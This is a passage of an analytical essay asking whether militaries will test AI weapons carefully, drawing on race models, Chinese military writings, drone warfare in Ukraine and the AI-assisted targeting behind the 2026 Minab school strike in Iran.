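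The teams in this model want their AI to work, and the winner suffers all the harm from its own disaster, unlike a commander whose drone hits bystanders. It still cuts safety. This weakens the reliability argument even where outsiders bear none of the harm. But a race in which the first to finish wins everything is an extreme case, since an army that fields a drone six months late has not usually lost a war.

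*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the leader always wins, for two states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, a lead raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1 in performance, that chance is 52 per cent if decisiveness is 1, and 99 per cent if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting safety.

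They also found that Armstrong and colleagues' result about information often reverses, and that two states that know each other's capabilities are usually safer than two that know only their own. With this knowledge, some states discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, while others discover that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive.

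The main example is the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 revealed that the two countries were close, and the United States sped up its own satellite programme. Its first launch attempt, that December, failed.

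In these examples, governments hurried because of what they believed about a rival, but Emery-Xu and colleagues do not show that either programme skipped particular safety tests. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right about information, AI-enabled weapons are a worrying case because their most important parts cannot be seen from outside.

In both of these models, states choose how much safety to give up but cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing.

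If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning even by taking big risks, the danger is greatest when the two states are level. But if enmity is high and the weaker state is fairly capable, the danger is greater while that state is behind, because it will deploy a risky system when it has no safer way to win. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

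Making a weapon safer can do more harm than good if it makes states less cautious. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Just above that figure, the state that is behind can hold back. Reducing the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. The same thing can happen in the game between two states. With a 25 per cent chance of war, halving *A* from 10 to 5 means that both states will field early and lose 5 each, when they might otherwise have tested and lost nothing. Large improvements avoid this problem because a safe enough weapon does little harm however early a state fields it.

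Stafford and colleagues also found that their main results hold when a disaster mostly harms the state that caused it. They cite Danzig's figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. The United States accepted those losses among its own people, which suggests that a military will take large risks with a new technology when it is fighting a powerful enemy.

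The numerical results also include a range similar to the middle range of the simpler game. When the incentive to take risks is moderate, each state may hold back only if it expects the other to.

### What Chinese military writers say about AI

The most dangerous competitor in that model is a capable state that is behind and badly wants to win. It is not obvious whether this describes China or the United States, because experts in each country often think their own side is behind.

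*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on 130 Chinese journal articles about military AI published from 2020 to 2022. It concentrates on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the Chinese experts thought the United States was ahead, and many saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake it.

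They also shared many of American testers' worries. They wrote that AI was fragile and hard to explain, and that an enemy could fool it with specially designed inputs. Several feared that unreliable systems would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start or escalate a war. Some added that soldiers would not use a system they did not trust, which is close to Horowitz's reason for expecting militaries to be careful.

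The writers also criticized China's testing, complaining that it was expensive, that standards were missing, and that nobody can try an autonomous weapon in every situation. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they are less intense than real fighting. The navy's Dalian academy also reported that some military data was still on paper.

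This is good evidence that not only Americans make the reliability argument, but weaker evidence of what China will do. Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA. Many lack access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed some opinions. The articles are also at least four years old, and AI has improved greatly since then. Most importantly, the authors still favoured developing the weapons. In the game, their doubts about China's *r* reduce the temptation to field first, but their belief that the Americans' *r* is high increases the fear of fielding second.

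More recent evidence points in both directions. In a report quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Josh Baughman of the China Aerospace Studies Institute wrote that the PLA wanted to be the first to use generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, widely in battle, but would not do so "until they can fully trust the technology". Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by the middle of the century. That would leave plenty of time for testing, though the PLA also has nearer goals.

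The PLA's purchasing looks faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI-related technology, including tools for command, surveillance and targeting. Most had fairly small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The paper takes this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Long trials could still follow a short prototype contract before fielding, so these timelines don't show that the PLA is skipping tests.

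The PLA's official newspaper insists that people must stay in charge of AI. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles by keyword. Articles stating that a human commander has the final decision over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while all articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The newspaper also warns that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at the wrong targets.

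These articles show the PLA's public position, but its officers may act differently. A military could also keep a promise that a commander will decide without testing the software that advises the commander.

Lim sees a deeper problem in China's military purges. By early 2026, President Xi Jinping had removed five of the six members he had appointed to the country's top military body in 2022. Frightened officers may now exaggerate how ready their units are, and those reports could end up in the data behind AI tools for planning and command. The newspaper discusses both false reporting and bad training data, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to faulty AI. If he is right, China's leaders could want reliable AI but be unable to tell that theirs is unreliable. Tools that rely on sensors, such as software for recognising ships, would be much less affected.

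### Russia, and what Americans expect of their rivals

The evidence on Russia is more indirect. Scharre reports that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. According to Stafford and colleagues, dangerous germs escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and one anthrax release caused a deadly outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. This record suggests a greater tolerance of accidents, including ones that killed the country's own people. But submarines and laboratories are a poor guide to how Russian engineers now test the software in a drone such as the V2U, because the engineers can try it in combat every day at little risk to their own side.

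In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, wrote that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than the United States would. Bresnick told Lawfare that many people in the United States worry that China will cut corners on testing because it feels a need to catch up.

Such expectations can push American choices in opposite directions. If the United States expects China to field such systems early, it has more reason to do the same. But the commission also thought that the hastily tested systems might be unsafe or unreliable, and a weapon that often fails is less of a threat. An official who considered both parts of the prediction would feel less hurried than one who considered only the first. Scharre found that senior American defence officials have sometimes described safety and ethics as constraints that their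 adversaries do not face, thereby treating poor testing as purely an advantage for the other side.

Chinese experts, meanwhile, worry about the American lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the weaker competitor feels pressure to gamble. If planners on both sides think they are behind, both may feel that pressure. The model does not cover this case, because its two states always know who is ahead.

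### Critics who deny that there is a race

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI development isn't a race because it has no finish line. Knowledge about AI also spreads through published papers, copied models, spying and researchers who change jobs. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. They argue that a leader that moves faster may just show its competitors what is possible.

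They also think that talk of a race helps to create one by setting off a security dilemma. Peter Quaranto also opposes racing but, unlike them, thinks it has already begun. In a 2026 article for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, he writes that the United States, China and others are racing to develop military AI and that this is contributing to record military spending.

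If Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are short, *G* and *L* are smaller than governments suppose. Halving both would double the thresholds in the game to 0.33 and 0.67, so states would have good reason to test in many more situations. Their argument is most convincing for general AI research, where copying is easy. They acknowledge that the United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades because building them takes factories and practical skill as well as knowledge. Weapons that combine AI with hardware may be harder to copy than AI research but easier than stealth aircraft.

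A short lead can also matter a great deal if a war starts during it. An army on a tense border can reasonably worry about facing jam-resistant drones next spring without any of its own, even if it does not believe the competition has a finish line. It would do better to ask how likely that war is, and calling the competition a "race" does not help it estimate that.

Professional officers may be less prone to this fear than the models assume. In Lushenko's survey, a rival's use of an AI system did not affect how much senior officers trusted the system. But the American decision to loosen testing rules came from civilian leaders, whom the survey did not cover.

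## Speed in combat and testing during war

An officer who ignores talk of an arms race may still want a weapon of doubtful reliability because it reacts faster than the enemy's. The fifth premise of the reliability argument therefore also holds only if the desire for reliable weapons outweighs the need for speed in combat.

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, suggested why the need for reliable weapons might not counteract pressure to field untested AI. He imagined rivals who had switched to "Terminators" while American machines still only helped humans. If the Terminators could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" Scharre quotes these remarks in slides for a talk on autonomous weapons.

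### When a fast, bad decision wins

Suppose an automatic gun duels a gun with a human crew. The crew hits with 80 per cent of its shots and the automatic gun with only 50 per cent, but the automatic gun always fires first. They take turns firing until one destroys the other.

Let *p* be the automatic gun's chance of hitting with each shot, *h* the crew's, and *W* the automatic gun's chance of winning. It wins at once with probability *p*. If both miss, the duel starts again with the same odds:

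*W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*W*, so *W* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*))

With these numbers, the automatic gun wins 56 per cent of the duels, although its aim is much worse than the crew's. If it can fire several shots before each of the crew's shots, it can be even less accurate and still win most duels.

| Automatic gun's shots before each crew shot | Accuracy it needs for an even chance |
|---|---|
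| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 6% |

However, a military facing faster machines can sometimes exploit their bad decisions instead of fielding faster machines of its own. If the crew sets out decoys that draw half of the automatic gun's shots, the gun's hit rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Firing one shot at a time, it then wins only 29 per cent of the duels.

The duel also assumes that there is an enemy to shoot at. Firing first at a fishing boat gains nothing, and a gun's hit rate against real enemies is a poor guide to how often it would make that mistake.

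Work said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate and that the Pentagon had not fully worked out what it would do then. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, take this as a sign that this restraint may not last.

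A year later, Work gave part of an answer when he pointed to operational testing, "where you convince yourself that the machines will do exactly what you expect" (Breaking Defense, 2017). He was thus relying on the military's own tests to keep out the fast, bad machines he had asked about.

### Speed, deterrence and false alarms

Horowitz took up the problem in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an outline of a talk with the same title, he focused on the potential of autonomous weapon systems to speed up combat and to reduce human control over choices in battle.

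Speed may tempt a state to attack first, since a fast enough attack might succeed before the enemy can respond. But Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports that Horowitz also expected doubt to discourage such attacks, because leaders cannot be sure that their own weapons will work or how the enemy has programmed its weapons to respond. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises further remarks by Horowitz, who said that a country fighting at machine speed could win or lose sooner.

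Here, doubt about whether the weapons are reliable is a reason not to start a war, but as before, a leader who overestimates them will not feel that doubt. Horowitz also thought an arms race could follow if fear of what others were doing outweighed officers' unease about unproven systems. Grauer asks in what political settings the military's doubts about a new system would prevail over civilian leaders' uncertainty about an enemy. The military's doubts did not prevail in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, in which a civilian secretary put speed first.

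Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, are more worried. They imagine two hostile states that expect war and have stationed swarms of armed drones close together. Each swarm must react to an attack within a split second or risk destruction. If one swarm misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, it may fire, and the other will fire back before anyone can intervene.

This danger could build up quickly. If two opposing swarms faced each other for 30 days, and each raised a false alarm once every 1,000 hours on average (an invented rate), the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 76 per cent. If people had time to check the alarms and caught nine out of ten false ones, the chance that at least one would lead to an attack would fall to about 13 per cent.

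If a swarm ran for 3,000 hours without a false alarm, testers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate was below one per 1,000 hours. But they could not test it against the real opponent's systems, because the other state keeps its software secret. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test interactions between opposing systems in advance or foresee all their results.

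Civilian software has already behaved this way. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played a large part in a sudden stock market crash in May 2010. The exchange had automatic circuit breakers that suspended trading, but Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) notes that battlefields have no such safeguard.

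The comparison is limited because the textbook-pricing programs were not programmed to avoid an absurd price, whereas a military has strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. Altmann and Sauer themselves say that the risk of machines rapidly killing their own side's troops gives militaries an incentive to keep humans in control. Scharre, who also fears a "flash war", told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that he expected fighting on that scale to be decades away.

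### Tasks where only a machine is fast enough

In some tasks, the speed of the enemy's attack determines how long a crew has to respond. If a ship first detects an incoming missile 20 kilometres away and the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the crew has 67 seconds to identify it, choose a weapon and fire. At 900 metres per second, the crew has 22 seconds. Several missiles may also arrive together from different directions.

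A defence that always waited for human approval would sometimes fire too late, which would also make it unreliable. Commanders therefore do not have to choose between speed and reliability when they automate this task. These weapons are also easier to test. Altmann and Sauer describe most of them as fixed in place or mounted on ships or trailers, limited to a narrow set of actions, and designed to fire at objects instead of people.

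Even so, Scharre told Rodriguez that militaries have rarely used the automatic modes in war, although such systems have existed since at least the 1980s. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were among the few real tests, and they showed the danger to friendly aircraft.

| Task | What limits the time | Can a person decide in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a missile | The missile's speed | Often not |
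| Responding to electronic attack | The enemy's machines | Often not |
| Finishing a drone attack after jamming | The loss of the radio link | No, because the pilot cannot reach the drone |
| Attacking a vehicle on the move | How long it stays in view | Usually, if the information arrives quickly |
| Bombing a fixed building | Mostly the attacker's own schedule | Yes |

Speed can be useful even when a commander could choose to act more slowly. A general who strikes many fixed targets on the first day may destroy missiles before the enemy can launch them. But the general could usually postpone the attack on one doubtful building, while a ship's crew has to respond to an incoming missile before it hits.

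### How jamming favours autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main pressure towards autonomy comes from broken radio links. Enemy jamming brought down nearly a third of the drones that Jajcay's team flew, and a drone that needs no link cannot fail that way. Such a drone also avoids the delay between a pilot's command and its response.

Jamming can make autonomy worthwhile even if the software is much worse than a pilot. Suppose a pilot hits 60 per cent of targets when the link holds, and software acting alone hits 30 per cent. If jamming stops a quarter of piloted drones, the pilot's overall rate is 45 per cent, which is still better than the software's. If jamming stops more than half, the pilot's rate falls below 30 per cent and the software becomes the better choice without having improved.

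Drone makers can add autonomy in stages, each of which leaves the pilot less able to stop a mistake. Many Ukrainian units already have the pilot choose the target and let software steer the final dive. The next stage is to let the software find the target itself, which helps if jamming begins before the pilot can see one.

The second stage is much harder. A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that the American Maven software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The Pentagon figures are at least two years old and concern image analysis, not drones in flight,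 but they show that software can be much less accurate than the people it replaces.

Scharre said in October 2025 that most drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled. AI guidance has spread since then, but drones controlled through fibre-optic cable also resist jamming, and a pilot still flies them. Jamming pushes an army towards autonomy only to the extent that the army lacks a better countermeasure.

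### Combat as a form of testing

Imitating a determined enemy is one of the hardest problems in operational testing. Combat removes that problem because a real enemy chooses the decoys, camouflage and jamming, and keeps changing them. An army at war also flies far more drone missions than a test range could, and often gets video from the drone until it hits something or loses its link.

Testing weapons during war can expose faults that years of earlier use did not. The American Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, had worked against enemies who could not jam it well. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that Russian jamming in Ukraine had cut its hit rate to below 10 per cent, and that Ukrainian forces had stopped using it in 2023. Ukraine also held off on new orders for the German HX-2 drone after it failed at the front.

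In both cases, users soon saw the problem and had a reason to complain. The maker had a reason to respond, because a unit that stops using a weapon will not order more. Ukrainian volunteers can put new software into service within weeks, so a useful complaint can lead to a better version while the same soldiers are still at the front.

Rare, dangerous failures produce much weaker feedback. Suppose a brigade flies 100 drones a day. In the next table, the jamming losses are those Jajcay recorded, and all the other figures are invented.

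| What goes wrong | Share of flights | Chance that the army recognises a case | Average wait for the first recognised case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming brings down the drone | 31% | 100% | Less than an hour |
| The drone hits friendly troops | 0.1% | 80% | 12.5 days |
| The drone hits a civilian vehicle | 0.1% | 5% | 200 days |

The last two failures are equally common, but the brigade would take 16 times as long to learn of the second one. On average, it would hit about 20 civilian vehicles before recognising that it had hit one. If the maker updated the software every two weeks, its engineers would hear of that first recognised case about 14 versions after the brigade began flying the drone, and they might not know which version had introduced the fault.

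The army learns least from flights in which a drone's software acts alone, because once jamming cuts the link, nobody can see what the software attacks unless another drone is filming.

A dangerous change can even look like an improvement in combat. Suppose an update makes the software quicker to decide that an object is a tank. The hit rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent, but the rate of attacks on civilian vehicles triples from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. In 100 flights, the brigade would notice about ten extra hits and probably no extra attacks on civilian vehicles, so the maker would keep the update.

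An army can look for these mistakes by sending another drone to film each strike or by checking reports from local people. But it has to use drones and analysts to learn about harm that its own soldiers do not suffer.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to speed up decisions about targets. The system is AI-enabled decision support, because officers still approve the strikes.

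CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven gathers intelligence from many sources (179 at US Central Command in 2024) on a single map. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. An officer can select one, see which aircraft or missiles could reach it, compare their travel times and fuel needs, and order a strike from the same screen. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help officers search documents and look for patterns.

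Much of Project Maven's speed comes from its single screen. Drew Cukor, who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, but it does not give an error rate for either team.

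In the first 24 hours of the war, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the operation was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that striking so many targets so quickly would have been almost impossible without AI.

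As with Lavender, striking more targets leads to more mistakes unless the error rate falls. A military that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes the same.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in May that his office was testing its algorithms carefully and that people and machines could catch each other's mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. But peak daily use of Maven's language models rose 45-fold during the war, which would have heavily strained any human check designed for the earlier workload.

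It is also unclear how much the pace achieved. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group in London that investigates civilian deaths, has identified 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. It had been part of the base until it was fenced off and turned into a school more than a decade earlier.

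The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) quotes an American official as saying that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack. The people choosing targets did not know this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst had recorded the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates.

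In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in the school strike and that Claude does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials who said that planners would have chosen the compound in advance, from a list that people had built over decades. In their view, AI might have prevented the attack, since software that compares old and new satellite pictures could have spotted the school's new walls and separate entrance.

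CNN had already reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. In July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by CNN's Cohen, gave a less innocent account of their decisions, citing three people familiar with the matter who described failures in the investigation and the targeting process. Two of them said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

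According to O'Connor, press reports citing American officials had by late November blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not yet released its own findings. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible, though he has also said that old intelligence or an American mistake may have been the cause.

The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web).

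The public evidence does not show whether Maven or Claude recommended the compound or moved it up the list. It also does not show whether Central Command made an optional check of the intelligence behind the target, or whether a slower staff using the same database would have noticed the school. "Too much reliance on AI" could mean that officers trusted a recommendation, or only that the system produced targets faster than they could check them.

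But if the reports about the warnings are right, Minab is strong evidence against the fifth premise even if AI made no mistake, because commanders overrode a working safeguard in the targeting system to save time. They faced less time pressure than a crew with a missile 22 seconds away, since the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war and the target was a fixed building.

The need for surprise is a better reason to check the target list before setting the date of an attack than to include a building whose file carried a warning. A defender of the commanders could argue that a surprise attack works only if it hits many targets at once, and that long checks might have given the Iranians time to prepare. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

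The strike also shows how testing a component can miss a danger. A test of Maven's image recognition would show whether the software could find a building in a picture, but not that an analyst's note was in another system. Scharre gave Rodriguez a Soviet example of the same weakness. In the 1980s a computer system called VRYAN collected signs that the United States might be preparing a surprise attack, but the KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so the agents filled the system with worthless information.

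### What the military learned from Minab

After an important strike, the American military normally reviews the damage in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, it had finished the first two, which pointed to American responsibility. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. They also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigators' findings, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

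An American official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Even if this is right, the war went on for months while most of the people choosing targets could not read the findings.

Combat therefore did not work as a quick test here, although the failure was highly visible. Satellite pictures showed the damage, and Iranian television showed the funeral. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

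By September, Central Command had tightened its targeting rules and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026). The added AI could work well if it finds changes that people overlook, but it is also another system to test. Witnesses told Congress that month that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

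The Minab strike drew attention because it killed so many children at once. A strike that killed two people in a misidentified car would be less likely to lead to an investigation, and so less likely to change a rule.

### Whether war makes armies more careful

Supporters of the reliability argument can reply that war should strengthen it, because a poor weapon that costs money in peacetime may cause soldiers' deaths in war. Scharre told Rodriguez that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield". The Ukrainian units that gave up Excalibur shells and the American submarine crews who forced a repair of their torpedoes behaved as this reply predicts.

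Soldiers with an alternative abandon weapons that keep failing, so it is too strong to make the opposite claim that an army in danger will accept anything that works at all. Ukraine's use of drones that miss four times out of five does give that claim some support, as does the haste before Minab.

Concern for soldiers' lives can also be a reason to skip tests. Suppose a new drone would save 50 soldiers a month, and a full test would take six months. During the test, 300 soldiers would die whom the drone could have saved. If skipping the test would leave faults that kill 20 of the army's own soldiers, a general who cared only about the troops would field the drone at once, because even a month's delay would lead to more deaths than the faults would. In peacetime the drone would save nobody, so the same general would test it first.

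The calculation depends on the drone being as useful as the general thinks. If it would really save only three soldiers a month, six months of testing would lead to 18 deaths and prevent 20, so testing would be slightly better. A general who believed the maker's promises would not find this out until the drone was in use.

It also leaves out everyone except the general's own soldiers. Suppose the same faults would also kill 400 civilians. Fielding the drone early would then lead to 420 deaths, and testing it first would lead to 300. A general who gave a civilian's life less than 70 per cent of the weight of a soldier's would still field it early, and could truthfully tell the troops that the decision was for their sake.
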